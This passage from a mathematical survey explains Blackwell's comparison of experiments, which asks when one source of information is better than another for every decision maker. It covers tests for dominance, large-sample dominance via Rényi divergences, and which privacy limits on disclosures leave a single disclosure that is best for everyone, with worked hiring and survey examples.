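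For example, suppose an employer has a cut-off of 0.2 and one applicant in five is qualified. She gains 0.8 from a good hire and loses 0.2 from a bad one. Multiplying the gain and the loss by their priors gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. An employer who gains or loses 0.32 on each hire, from a pool in which half the applicants are qualified, has the same two products. Both value the noisy test at 0.16 × 3/4 − 0.16 × 1/4 = 0.08, and they would also agree on the value of any other exam.

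The condition that p has no zeros is necessary. An agent who is certain that a state will not occur gains nothing from an experiment that detects it, so she may be indifferent between two experiments that other people rank strictly.

This independence is useful to anyone who designs a disclosure for people whose priors she doesn't know. If one disclosure dominates another, people who disagree about how many applicants are qualified will each expect to do at least as well with the dominant one. The independence also explains how garbling, which is defined without a prior, can be equivalent to a condition on posteriors, which depend on the prior.

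### Who proved it

Blackwell's 1951 paper did not settle the general case, although authors often date the theorem to it, as Liang does. Blackwell proved that a garbling is never more informative than the original, for any number of states, but he proved the converse only for two states. He wrote that whether the two comparisons were equivalent in general "is not known". He called P "sufficient" for Q where a modern author would call Q a garbling of P.

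Blackwell's proof for two states repeatedly spread out the posteriors of the less informative experiment, without using a separating hyperplane. Each step took all the probability inside some interval and moved it to the two ends, keeping the average belief the same. With well-chosen intervals, these steps approached the posteriors of the more informative experiment, and a convergence theorem of the probabilist Joseph Doob supplied the limit. Two steps, one on the interval from 1/2 to 1 and one on the interval from 0 to 1/2, turn the posteriors of the noisy test into those of the reveal-or-silence experiment with r = 1/2. Blackwell also reported Sherman's remark that Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya's book *Inequalities* already contained the finite version of this result, "somewhat disguised".

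Sherman and Stein then proved the equivalence for experiments with finitely many outcomes and any finite number of states. Blackwell credited them in 1953, when he gave a new proof and removed the restriction on the number of outcomes. Bertschinger and Rauh call the result the Sherman–Stein–Blackwell theorem. Strassen (1965), in *The Existence of Probability Measures with Given Marginals*, also credited Cartier and deduced the theorem from a more general result about linear functionals. He also found the conditions under which a given sequence of distributions can come from a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its current value. A Bayesian's beliefs form a martingale, so his work has become a standard reference for results about posteriors.

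Sinander (2026), in *Not Strassen's theorem*, argues that one of these results does not belong to Strassen. Suppose that the state is a number, such as an applicant's productivity, and that the employer cares only about its expected value. The distributions of that expected value that some signal can produce are exactly the mean-preserving contractions of the distribution of productivity. These are the distributions under which the average of every convex function is no higher than it is under the distribution of productivity. Strassen's theorem guarantees that some pair of random variables has the required distributions and the required relationship. But in the employer's problem one of the variables, the productivity of actual applicants, is already given, and the task is to construct a signal about it. Sinander closes the gap with one more step and finds versions of the correct result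 in a 1929 paper by Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya and in Blackwell's 1951 paper. The objection is to the attribution and the reasoning, and it does not change which distributions are achievable.

Later authors have mostly looked for shorter proofs. Crémer's *A simple proof of Blackwell's "comparison of experiments" theorem* (1982) and Leshno and Spector's *An elementary proof of Blackwell's theorem* (1992) each give a proof of about five pages. De Oliveira's proof by diagrams also extends to information that arrives over time, where the noise on each date can depend only on the signals received so far. It extends as well to groups in which each player receives a separate signal.

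### Which other rankings have a noise description?

Blackwell's theorem describes the same ranking in two ways, by what information is worth and by how to produce it. In *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*, Yang and Yang (2026) determine which other rankings can be described in both ways.

A value description uses a class of test functions on beliefs, and one distribution of posteriors ranks above another if every function in the class has at least as high an average under the first as under the second. An information description uses a set of permitted movements, each specifying how every belief splits into later ones, and one distribution ranks above another if a permitted movement turns the second into the first. This is garbling in reverse, as when 3/4 splits into 1 and 1/2. For Blackwell's ranking, the test functions are the convex functions, and the permitted movements are all those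 in which the later beliefs average to the belief they split from.

Apart from some technical conditions, Yang and Yang prove that a ranking has both descriptions exactly when it has a class of test functions that is closed under taking the maximum, meaning that if g and h are in the class, so is max(g, h). To see why this is necessary, suppose that a movement from belief x never lowers the average of g or of h. The average of max(g, h) after the movement is at least the average of g, which is at least g(x), and likewise it is at least h(x). So the movement never lowers the average of max(g, h) either, and a ranking defined by such movements must include max(g, h) among its test functions. Strassen and Meyer's work in the 1960s had already shown that closure under the maximum is sufficient. Yang and Yang's new result is the converse, so no other rankings have both descriptions.

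A ranking that uses only the quadratic score fails the test. Its test functions are q², multiplied by any non-negative number, plus any linear function. With equal priors, it ranks the noisy test above the reveal-or-silence experiment with r = 1/5. No set of permitted movements can reproduce this ranking. Starting from a single belief, every split that preserves the average raises the mean of q², so all such splits would have to be permitted. Those splits define Blackwell's ranking, and they cannot turn the reveal-or-silence experiment's posteriors of 0, 1/2 and 1 into 1/4 and 3/4, because a belief of 0 or 1 cannot split.

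Bayes' rule fixes the average posterior, so every linear function has the same average under any two experiments with the same prior. The class must therefore contain all linear functions. It must then also contain their maxima, which generate all the convex functions. Blackwell's ranking is therefore the least demanding one that has both descriptions and is compatible with Bayes' rule. A ranking that ignores some decision problems in order to rank more pairs of experiments has no matching description in terms of permitted movements. Yang and Yang mention the order that Erich Lehmann proposed in 1988 as an example.

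Stronger rankings are possible, with more test functions, some of them not convex, and fewer permitted movements. For these rankings, any two permitted movements carried out in succession must amount to another permitted movement. Each ranking that meets this condition has exactly one class of test functions and one set of movements that match each other. Yang and Yang's examples include signals that must preserve privacy.

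## How is dominance tested, and how often does it fail?

Dominance requires one experiment to be at least as good as another in infinitely many decision problems, so nobody can check them one by one. With two states, it is enough to check the threshold problems. With more states, no comparable set of problems is enough, and the general method is to search for a garbling that turns the first experiment into the second.

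### Two states: one cut-off at a time

With two states and finitely many actions, a value function is a chain of straight segments whose slope rises at each corner. We can rebuild it from left to right, starting with the line that contains the first segment. If the slope rises by w at a corner t, adding w × max(q − t, 0) reproduces the rise, because that function is zero up to t and has slope 1 afterwards. The problem with two bets and a safe option has corners at 1/3 and 4/5, where the slope rises from −3 to 0 and then to 5/2:

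max(3(1 − q), 2, 5q/2) = 3 − 3q + 3 max(q − 1/3, 0) + (5/2) max(q − 4/5, 0).

For a smooth value function, the sum becomes an integral, and the weight on cut-off t is the function's second derivative at t. The quadratic score puts a weight of 2 on every cut-off. The logarithmic score puts a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)) on cut-off t, which grows without limit as t approaches 0 or 1. More generally, Chen (2025) states in *Ranking Statistical Experiments via the Linear Convex Order and the Lorenz Zonoid* that every convex function on an interval, if its slopes at the ends are finite, is a linear function plus a mixture of threshold functions with non-negative weights.

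The linear part has the same average under every experiment with the same prior, so the gain from an experiment in any problem is a weighted sum of its gains in threshold problems. One experiment therefore dominates another exactly when it is at least as good for every employer with a cut-off between 0 and 1. The noisy test's gain is 1/24 at the cut-off 1/3 and zero at 4/5, so its gain in the problem above is 3 × 1/24 = 0.125.

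QuantEcon also states the test using cumulative distributions. Let F(s) be the probability that the posterior q is at most s. The area under F from 0 to t equals the average of max(t − q, 0), which is the average of max(q − t, 0) plus t minus the prior. One experiment therefore dominates another exactly when the area under its F from 0 to t is at least as large for every t. Economists use the same test to compare the riskiness of investments with equal average returns.

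If the experiments have finitely many signals, we can test whether P dominates Q by comparing the employer's expected payoffs only at cut-offs t equal to the posteriors of P. Her payoff from P is linear in t between neighbouring posteriors of P, while her payoff from Q is convex in t. So if P is at least as good at both ends of such an interval, it is at least as good throughout. We don't need to check t = 0 and t = 1 because all experiments tie there.

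### Reveal-or-silence against the noisy test

The reveal-or-silence experiment has posteriors of 0, 1/2 and 1, so checking t = 1/2 is enough to tell whether it dominates the noisy test. At t = 1/2, the reveal-or-silence experiment gives the employer r/2 × 1/2 = r/4 and the noisy test gives 1/8, so the reveal-or-silence experiment dominates exactly when r is at least 1/2. The noisy test never dominates the reveal-or-silence experiment, because at t = 3/4 the noisy test gives 0 and the reveal-or-silence experiment gives r/8.

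| Cut-off t | Noisy test | Reveal-or-silence, r = 0.4 | Reveal-or-silence, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.025 |

When r = 0.4, neither experiment dominates. Employers with cut-offs between 5/12 and 7/12 prefer the noisy test, because they are nearly undecided at the prior and even weak evidence can change their decision. Those with cut-offs outside that range prefer the reveal-or-silence experiment. When r = 0.5, the employer with t = 1/2 is indifferent and nobody prefers the noisy test.

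The test is even simpler if P has only two signals, which lead to a posterior a below the prior and a posterior b above it. An employer with t = b gains nothing from P. If P dominates Q, she must also gain nothing from Q, so Q has no posterior above b. Similarly, Q has no posterior below a. A two-signal experiment therefore dominates exactly those experiments whose posteriors all lie between its own. Exam A has posteriors of 0 and 2/3, and exam B has posteriors of 1/3 and 1. Neither range contains the other, so the exams are incomparable.

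To get a rough idea of how often dominance fails, suppose we draw two such tests at random, choosing the low and high posteriors independently. The test with the lower low posterior also has the higher high posterior half the time, so half of all pairs are incomparable.

### Why one number cannot settle it

With r = 0.4, the reveal-or-silence experiment carries 0.4 bits of mutual information about the state, more than twice the noisy test's 0.19 (approximately). But it is worse for someone who has to guess the state, because their guess is right 70 per cent of the time with the reveal-or-silence experiment and 75 per cent with the noisy test.

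Mutual information can still rule out dominance. QuantEcon notes that a strictly dominant experiment has strictly higher mutual information, because entropy is strictly concave. The noisy test carries less than 0.4 bits, so it cannot dominate an experiment that carries 0.4 bits. But higher mutual information does not guarantee dominance. When r is at least 0.19 but below 0.5, the reveal-or-silence experiment carries more information than the noisy test without dominating it.

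Neither mutual information nor any other single-number measure can reproduce dominance. Under such a measure, any two experiments are either ranked or tied, but dominance leaves many pairs unordered.

### Why three states are harder

With three states, beliefs fill a triangle. The value function of a two-action problem has two flat pieces that meet in a straight crease running from one side of the triangle to another. If an agent instead has to name a state that is *not* the true one, and gets 1 if she succeeds, her value function is 1 − min(p₁, p₂, p₃), where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of the states. This function has three creases, which meet at the centre of the triangle and stop there. No mixture of two-action value functions can have this shape, because each crease in the mixture would cross the whole triangle, and adding convex functions never cancels any part of a crease.

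Problems with more actions have more complicated patterns of creases, and no convenient list of basic patterns generates them all. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019) quote the economist Ian Jewitt as calling the basic patterns "too complex to be of service" in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*.

Comparing the states two at a time does not solve the problem either, as Bertschinger and Rauh's two experiments show. There are three equally likely states. The first experiment reveals the state half of the time, and the second always rules out a false state at random. Someone who already knows that the state is either 1 or 2 learns which it is with probability 1/2 from either experiment, and otherwise learns nothing useful. The same is true of every other pair, so the experiments are equivalent for every pair of states. But someone without this prior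 knowledge can name the true state with probability 2/3 using the first experiment and 1/2 using the second, and can name a false state with probability 5/6 using the first and with certainty using the second. Neither experiment therefore dominates the other.

### Searching for the noise

By Blackwell's theorem, P dominates Q exactly when some noise matrix M satisfies PM = Q. The entries of M must be non-negative, and each row must add up to 1. All these conditions are linear, so when both experiments have finitely many signals, a linear program can determine whether such an M exists. With three states and ten signals in each experiment, the program has 100 unknowns, which are the entries of M, and 40 equations. If no such M exists, the dual of the linear program gives the payoffs of a decision problem in which Q is strictly better than P.

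QuantEcon runs this search numerically, looking for the noise matrix with the smallest error. For the three-grade exam, it recovers the clerk's garbling into "high" and "low" with an error of about 0.000000005. The best matrix it finds for turning "high" and "low" back into three grades leaves an error of 0.14.

For the experiment that rules out a false state, we can do the search by hand. The clerk must turn a message that reveals the state, or silence, into one of the reports "not 1", "not 2" and "not 3". Silence can occur in state 1 but the report "not 1" cannot, so he must never turn silence into "not 1". The same reasoning excludes "not 2" and "not 3", which leaves him nothing to report after silence. This is true however rarely silence occurs, so an experiment that reveals the state 99 per cent of the time still does not dominate one that merely rules out a false state.

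The test is simpler when P has as many signals as there are states. Liu (2026) proves in *Blackwell Boundaries* that if the posteriors of P are the corners of a triangle, or of its higher-dimensional counterpart, then P dominates Q exactly when every posterior of Q lies inside that shape. Each point in the shape is a weighted average of the corners in exactly one way, and those weights determine the clerk's noise. With two states, this test becomes the rule for two-signal experiments.

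For P to dominate Q, each of Q's posteriors must be a weighted average of P's posteriors, but this condition is not sufficient when P has more signals than there are states. The reveal-or-silence experiment always meets it, because its posteriors include certainty about each state. It may still fail to dominate Q because it reveals the state too rarely.

### The linear convex order

The linear program requires finitely many signals. Chen studies a weaker ranking that is easier to check when the signals are continuous. If we assign each state a number, such as the applicant's productivity in that state, each signal leads to an expected productivity. We can then use threshold functions, as in the two-state case, to compare the distributions of expected productivity under two experiments. P ranks above Q in the *linear convex order* if, for every way of assigning numbers to the states, the distribution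 under P is a mean-preserving spread of the distribution under Q.

This condition is the same as being at least as good in every problem with two actions, because a choice between two actions depends only on the expected difference between their payoffs, and the differences in each state are one possible assignment of numbers to the states. Testing it with three states requires a search over two parameters, rather than over the cut-off alone as with two states. Chen shows that the ranking also covers problems with more actions if the actions have a natural order and, for every belief, the expected payoff rises to a single peak and then falls along that order.

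The ranking has a geometric form. An experiment's *Lorenz zonoid* is the set of all lists of hiring rates, one per state, that an employer can achieve with it, and P ranks above Q exactly when P's zonoid contains Q's. For the reveal-or-silence experiment with r = 0.4, the zonoid is the band of pairs of rates that differ by at most 0.4. For the noisy test, it is the parallelogram with corners at (0, 0), (3/4, 1/4), (1, 1) and (1/4, 3/4). Neither contains the other, because (3/4, 1/4) is outside the band and (0.4, 0) is in the band but outside the parallelogram.

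The linear convex order is equivalent to Blackwell dominance when there are two states, but with three or more it is necessary for dominance and not sufficient. In the three-state example, the zonoid of the experiment that reveals the state half of the time contains the other experiment's zonoid, but the agent who has to name a false state prefers the other experiment. For each of her three actions, some strategy with the first experiment takes that action as often in each state as she would with the second, but no single strategy does this for all three.

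### Normally distributed information

Dominance has a simple and complete test in one important case with continuous signals, where the state is a list of numbers, such as an applicant's ability and reliability, and the posterior after every signal is normal (Gaussian). The signal may change the posterior's mean but not its covariance matrix, which records the remaining uncertainty about each number and how the errors are related. Kolchinsky (2026), in *Redundancy and Synergy in Multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell Order*, proves that source B dominates source A exactly when A's posterior covariance matrix minus B's is positive semidefinite, meaning that no weighted sum of the numbers has a higher posterior variance under B than under A. Hansen and Torgersen had proved this in 1974 for sources that are jointly normal with the state.

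The condition is necessary because a decision maker may need to estimate any one of these weighted sums, and if her penalty is the squared error, her expected loss is the posterior variance of that sum. It is also sufficient, because a normal distribution with a larger covariance matrix is an average of normal distributions that have the smaller matrix and whose means are normally distributed around the original mean. Each posterior of A is therefore an average of posteriors that B could produce.

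If the state is a single number, any two such sources are comparable, and the one with the lower posterior variance is better for everyone. If the state is two numbers, some sources are not comparable. Suppose ability and reliability are independent and each has variance 1. One source reports ability with noise of variance 1, and the other reports reliability with the same noise variance. The first reduces the variance of ability to 1/2 and leaves that of reliability at 1, while the second does the reverse. Neither source dominates, although each provides half a bit of information.

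A source can also fail to dominate even when it is more precise about each trait separately. Suppose source A leaves two traits with variances of 0.6 each and no covariance, while source B leaves variances of 0.5 and a covariance of 0.4. B is better for anyone who cares about only one trait. But the variance of the traits' sum is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 under A and 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8 under B, so an employer who cares about the total prefers A.

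Incomparability becomes more common as the number of traits grows. If two sources measure ten independent traits with independent noise, and we draw each precision at random, the probability that one of the sources is more precise about all ten is 1 in 512.

### Experiments that become comparable after repetition

Some incomparable experiments become comparable when both are repeated. Two independent runs of the reveal-or-silence experiment with r = 0.4 are both silent with probability 0.36, so they reveal the state with probability 0.64. At the cut-off t = 1/2, they give the employer 0.64/4 = 0.16. Two runs of the noisy test still give 0.125, because the second run adds nothing at this cut-off. The pair of reveal-or-silence runs therefore dominates the pair of noisy tests, although neither experiment dominates the other when each is run once.

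Mu and colleagues say that P dominates Q *in large samples* if n independent runs of P dominate n runs of Q for every sufficiently large n. Blackwell raised the question of repeated experiments in 1951, and Torgersen (1970) and Azrieli (2014) gave examples of pairs that become comparable. Mu and colleagues characterise nearly all such pairs for two states. Their condition uses the Rényi divergences, a family of measures of how different the signal probabilities are in the two states. For each positive order α other than 1, the divergence is

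ln(Σ p₁(s)^α p₀(s)^(1−α)) / (α − 1),

where p₁(s) and p₀(s) are the probabilities of signal s in states 1 and 0, and the sum runs over all signals. The value at α = 1 is the limit. A second family exchanges the two states.

Each additional independent run multiplies the sum inside the logarithm by its one-run value, so n runs have n times the divergence of one. Two experiments therefore rank the same on any of these divergences whether each is run once or a thousand times. Each divergence also rises with the expected payoff in a particular decision problem, so P can strictly dominate Q at some sample size only if all of P's divergences are higher than Q's. Mu and colleagues prove that this condition is also sufficient for large-sample dominance, except in borderline cases where the most extreme posteriors of the two experiments coincide.

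The order α = 1/2 is decisive for the running examples. At this order, the sum is 1 − r for the reveal-or-silence experiment and 2√(3/16), or about 0.866, for the noisy test. A smaller sum means a larger divergence, so the reveal-or-silence experiment dominates in large samples when r is above about 0.134. Dominance requires r to be at least 0.5 with one run of each experiment and at least about 0.293 with two. Dominance can also fail after more runs. With r = 0.2, it holds for 14 runs, fails for 15, and holds again from 16 onwards.

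Some pairs of experiments remain incomparable however often they are repeated. One of the two exams passes every qualified applicant, so repeating it can never prove that someone is qualified, while repeating the other can never prove that someone is unqualified. An experiment that dominates in large samples can also have lower mutual information. In an example from Mu and colleagues, an experiment that reveals the state half of the time dominates a test that is right 90 per cent of the time once both are repeated often enough, although a single run of the experiment provides 0.50 bits of information and a single run of the test provides 0.53.

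Comparability also depends on what people already know. Suppose every employer has one result from the noisy test and can add either a second run or the reveal-or-silence experiment with r = 0.4. Adding the reveal-or-silence experiment gives posteriors of 0, 1/4, 3/4 and 1, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. At t = 3/4 this gives 0.05, compared with 0.047 from two noisy tests, and by symmetry the difference is the same at t = 1/4. Every employer therefore prefers to add the reveal-or-silence experiment, although employers with no other information would disagree about which experiment is better. Mu and colleagues prove that, apart from borderline cases, some additional source can make P dominate Q exactly when all of P's Rényi divergences are higher than Q's.

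For three or more states, Mu and colleagues conjectured that a similar set of inequalities would suffice. *Matrix Majorization in Large Samples* (Farooq, Fritz and colleagues, 2023) proved a slightly weaker result, which requires strict inequality in some limiting cases where the conjecture allowed ties. It left open whether this difference matters. *Multivariate Majorization of Continuous Statistical Experiments* (Haapasalo, 2026) extended the result to continuous signals and used the same divergences to calculate how many runs of one experiment can replace a run of another in large samples.

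Liu has since shown that the difference does matter, with a counterexample to the conjecture that has three states and two signals:

| | P, first signal | P, second signal | Q, first signal | Q, second signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| State 1 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| State 2 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 11/15 | 4/15 |

This pair satisfies all the conjectured conditions, but P does not dominate Q at any sample size. Each outcome has two ratios, its probability in state 1 and its probability in state 2, each divided by its probability in state 0. For every outcome of n runs of P, the product of these ratios is (16/25)ⁿ. If Q produces its second signal n times, the ratios are (6/5)ⁿ and (8/15)ⁿ, which have the same product. All these pairs of ratios therefore lie on one branch of a hyperbola, and no point on that curve is an average of other points on it. Since garbling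 averages the ratios, P could dominate Q only if some outcome of P had a first ratio of (6/5)ⁿ. This is impossible because P's first ratio is always a power of 2 divided by 5ⁿ, and 6ⁿ is never a power of 2.

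## When does a set of permitted disclosures contain one that is best for everyone?

A recommender who may not reveal everything can still choose among many disclosures. Under mild conditions, each employer has a best one among them, but it may differ from one employer to the next. A greatest disclosure is one that is best for every employer. Whether one exists depends on the form of the rule that limits what the recommender may reveal.

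### A best disclosure for each decision problem

If the set of permitted disclosures is closed, meaning that the limit of a sequence of permitted disclosures is also permitted, then every decision problem has a best permitted disclosure. With finitely many states, the distributions of posteriors form a compact set, and the value of a disclosure changes continuously with its distribution of posteriors, so it reaches a maximum on any closed subset. If the set of permitted disclosures is not closed, there may be no best disclosure for anyone. For example, if the recommender may use the reveal-or-silence experiment with any r below 1/2, she can always do better by raising r a little.

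A closed set also contains undominated disclosures. The agent with the quadratic score has a strictly convex value function, so a strictly more informative disclosure gives her a strictly higher score. Her best permitted disclosure is therefore undominated. If a permitted disclosure is dominated, we can replace it with an undominated one by picking her favourite among the permitted disclosures that dominate it. *Privacy-Constrained Signals* gets the same result by taking the limit of a sequence of increasingly informative disclosures.

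This agent's choice also gives a test for a greatest disclosure. If a greatest disclosure exists, it is optimal for her, and any disclosure she values equally is equivalent to it. Solving her problem therefore gives the only candidate, up to equivalence.

The candidate G, the agent's best disclosure, is greatest exactly when every two permitted disclosures have a permitted upper bound, meaning a permitted disclosure that dominates both. If G is greatest, it is an upper bound for every pair. Conversely, suppose every pair has a permitted upper bound, and let P be any other permitted disclosure. Then some permitted disclosure dominates both G and P. It cannot be strictly more informative than G, so it is equivalent to G, and G dominates P. A closed set with no greatest disclosure therefore contains two disclosures that have no permitted upper bound.

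### Budgets and message limits

If every disclosure is permitted, full disclosure is best for everyone. Now suppose that the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability and that the recommender may disclose at most as much mutual information as the noisy test provides, about 0.1887 bits. The reveal-or-silence experiment carries r bits, so it also reaches this limit when r = 0.1887. The guesser does better with the noisy test, but the employer with a cut-off of 3/4 does better with the reveal-or-silence experiment.

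Neither disclosure dominates the other, so any disclosure that dominated both would be strictly more informative than each. It would then carry strictly more mutual information and exceed the budget. No permitted disclosure dominates both, so the permitted set has no greatest disclosure.

The same argument works for a budget on any measure that rises strictly with informativeness. For example, if the recommender may improve the quadratic score by at most 1/16, the noisy test and the reveal-or-silence experiment with r = 1/4 both use up the budget.

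Some budgets do leave a greatest disclosure. Suppose instead that the guesser may be right at most 75 per cent of the time. Then the employer with a cut-off of 1/2 can expect a payoff of at most 1/8. The expected payoff from any disclosure is a convex function of the cut-off t that equals 1/2 at t = 0 and 0 at t = 1. It therefore lies on or below the straight lines that join 1/2 at t = 0, 1/8 at t = 1/2, and 0 at t = 1. The reveal-or-silence experiment with r = 1/2 lies exactly on those lines, so it dominates every permitted disclosure. Information that doesn't change a guess doesn't affect the guesser's accuracy, so the recommender can add it without using up the budget.

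If every garbling of a permitted disclosure is also permitted, a greatest disclosure exists exactly when the permitted disclosures are all the garblings of one experiment. *Privacy-Constrained Signals* calls a rule that permits exactly the garblings of one experiment "single-bound privacy". The limit on the guesser's accuracy is such a rule, although it doesn't look like one, but the limit on mutual information is not.

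A limit on the number of messages also leads to disagreement. Suppose ability has three equally likely levels and the recommender can report only a pass or a fail. An employer who needs the very best applicants wants the passing bar between the top and middle levels, while one who only wants to avoid the worst wants it between the middle and bottom. A disclosure that dominated both reports would have to reveal whether ability is at the top level and whether it is at the bottom, so it would reveal the level itself, which takes three messages.

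This limit leaves infinitely many undominated disclosures. The two posteriors of a two-message disclosure lie on a straight line through the prior, which is at the centre of the triangle of beliefs. Liu notes that the simplex test for dominance also works when an experiment has fewer signals than there are states, so one two-message disclosure dominates another exactly when the segment between its posteriors contains the other's posteriors. A disclosure is therefore undominated if its segment reaches the edge of the triangle at both ends, and every direction through the centre gives one such segment.

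### When every posterior must stay within limits

Many privacy rules limit what any single message may reveal, rather than the total. They require every posterior to lie in a set M that contains the prior. Suppose M is closed and convex. Garbling averages posteriors, so convexity ensures that every garbling of a permitted disclosure is also permitted.

An *extreme point* of M is a belief in M that does not lie strictly between two other beliefs in M. If M is a polygon, its extreme points are its corners. Xu and Zhao (2025) prove in *Privacy Structure and Blackwell Frontier* that a permitted disclosure is undominated exactly when all its posteriors are extreme points of M. If some posterior is not extreme, the recommender can split it into two other permitted posteriors that average to it, which gives a strictly more informative disclosure. No such split is possible if every posterior is extreme.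 For infinitely many states, the proof uses Choquet's theorem to write each belief in M as an average of extreme points.

A greatest disclosure exists exactly when the prior is an average of extreme points in only one way. An undominated disclosure is a way of writing the prior as such an average, with the probabilities of the posteriors as weights. If a greatest disclosure exists, it is at least as informative as every undominated one. No permitted disclosure is strictly more informative than an undominated one, so all undominated disclosures are equivalent to the greatest. Conversely, if there is only one undominated disclosure, it is greatest, because splitting the posteriors of any permitted disclosure into extreme points gives an undominated disclosure that is at least as informative.

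When the prior is inside M and not on its boundary, this happens exactly when M is a *simplex*, meaning a segment, a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional counterpart. Every point in a simplex is an average of the corners in exactly one way. To see why no other shape works, suppose M lies in a plane. Choose any extreme point and draw a line from it through the prior to another point of M just beyond the prior. The prior is an average of these two points, and the second point is itself an average of extreme points. So for every extreme point, there is a way to write the prior as an average that includes it. If there is only one way to write the prior, it must use all the extreme points. But by Carathéodory's theorem, three are always enough in a plane, so M has only three and is a triangle. The same proof works in higher dimensions, with one more extreme point for each added dimension.

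Small changes in a rule can therefore determine whether a greatest disclosure exists. Suppose there are three equally likely states and no message may lower the probability of any state below 1/6. The set M of permitted posteriors is then a triangle with corners (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). The greatest disclosure names the true state with probability 2/3 and each false state with probability 1/6.

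If instead no message may raise the probability of any state above 1/2, M is again a triangle, with corners such as (1/2, 1/2, 0), and the greatest disclosure rules out one false state at random. If the limit is 0.6, M is a hexagon with corners such as (0.6, 0.4, 0), and there is no greatest disclosure. Raising the limit from 1/2 to 0.6 harms no decision maker, because every disclosure that was permitted before is still permitted, but decision makers no longer agree on which disclosure is best.

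If the prior is on the boundary of M, only the part of the boundary around it matters. Suppose no message may raise the probability of state 1 above its prior of 1/3. Since the posteriors average to the prior, no message can lower it either. M has four corners, but every posterior must lie on the side between (1/3, 2/3, 0) and (1/3, 0, 2/3). The greatest disclosure uses these two posteriors. It sends one message in state 2, the other in state 3, and either with equal probability in state 1.

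Requiring a disclosure to be independent of a sensitive trait also restricts posteriors to a convex set. But if employers' payoffs do not depend on the trait, one disclosure can be best for every employer even when that set is not a simplex.

### Limits on odds with two states

A common rule limits how far a message may shift the odds between any two states. If the limit is threefold, the posterior odds must be between one third of the prior odds and three times the prior odds. By Bayes' rule, no message may then be more than three times as likely in one state as in another. The rule therefore permits the same disclosures for every prior that gives each state some probability. When the state is a person's own data, computer scientists call this rule local differential privacy. The better-known form of differential privacy concerns noise added to the answers a database gives.

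With two equally likely states and a threefold limit, the posterior probability of state 1 must lie between 1/4 and 3/4, so M is a segment. The noisy test is the most informative permitted disclosure because it is the only one that puts every posterior at an end of M. If only one applicant in five is qualified, the permitted posteriors run from 1/13 to 3/7, but the noisy test's matrix still produces the two ends.

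Survey researchers call the noisy test randomised response. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 to give people some deniability when they answer sensitive questions. *Context-Aware Local Differential Privacy* (2019) proves that, with two possible answers and the same limit in both directions, randomised response is best by every measure of usefulness that further processing cannot raise. These measures include mutual information and the value of every decision problem. Randomised response is best by all of them because adding noise to its output can reproduce any other permitted disclosure.

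The paper also treats the case where only one answer is sensitive. Suppose a message may raise the odds of the sensitive answer by at most a factor of three, but may rule it out completely. With equal priors, the probability of the sensitive answer after any message must then lie between 0 and 3/4. In the greatest disclosure, people for whom the sensitive answer is true always give it, and everyone else gives it with probability 1/3. Mangat proposed this survey method.

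With two states, a closed convex M is either a segment or a single point. So however M limits the posteriors, the permitted disclosures include a greatest one, whatever the prior.

### Limits on odds with three states

Suppose there are three equally likely states and the odds between any two may move at most twofold. At a corner of M, each state's probability is proportional to a weight of either 1 or 2. If a state's weight were between these values, we could move it slightly up or down without breaking the limit, so the belief would not be a corner. M is therefore a hexagon whose corners are (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) and their rearrangements.

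Xu and Zhao show in general that every division of the states into two groups gives two corners, depending on which group's probability the message raises. (Their corollary gives this as the condition for a disclosure to be permitted, but it is the condition for a disclosure to be undominated, as in *Privacy-Constrained Signals*.) With n states there are 2ⁿ − 2 corners, or 1,022 for ten states.

Three of the undominated disclosures show the disagreement. The first has three messages, each favouring one state and leading to a posterior such as (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). The second also has three messages, but each counts against one state and leads to a posterior such as (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). The third has two messages and reports whether the state is 1, but is wrong with probability 1/3. Its posteriors are (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), with probability 4/9, and (1/5, 2/5, 2/5), with probability 5/9. The table gives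 the probability of success for an agent who must name the true state and for one who must name a false state. It also gives the expected payoff for an employer who wants to hire only in state 1 and has a cut-off of 1/3.

| Disclosure | Name the true state | Name a false state | Employer, t = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours one state | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.056 |
| Counts against one state | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.044 |
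| Reports whether it is state 1 | 0.444 | 0.778 | 0.074 |

Each disclosure is the best of the three for one of these agents. An agent trying to name the true state needs one state to stand out as likely, while an agent trying to name a false state needs one to stand out as unlikely. Because of the limit on odds, no message can do both as well as possible.

The recommender still needs to consider only five disclosures: the two with three messages, and a yes-or-no report about each of the three states. An agent's expected payoff is linear in the weights on the six corners, so some disclosure that uses as few corners as possible is always best for her, and these five are the only ones that do. Every other undominated disclosure is a mixture of the five.

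Researchers in differential privacy often look for the best disclosure for one measure at a time. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2014), in *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy*, consider a broad class of convex measures, including mutual information and the value of any decision problem. For each measure, some best disclosure has no more messages than states, and each message's probabilities in any two states are either equal or differ by the full permitted ratio. Such a disclosure can be found by solving a linear program with one variable for each subset of the states. *Factorization by extremal privacy mechanisms* (2025) shows that any disclosure within the limit is a composition of two steps, one of which has this extreme form.

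The best disclosure can change with the strictness of the limit, even for a single agent. Suppose there are four equally likely states and the agent is scored by the logarithmic rule, so she values a disclosure by its mutual information with the state.

| Limit on odds | Each message favours one state | Each message favours two states |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.078 bits | 0.082 bits |
| Threefold | 0.208 bits | 0.189 bits |

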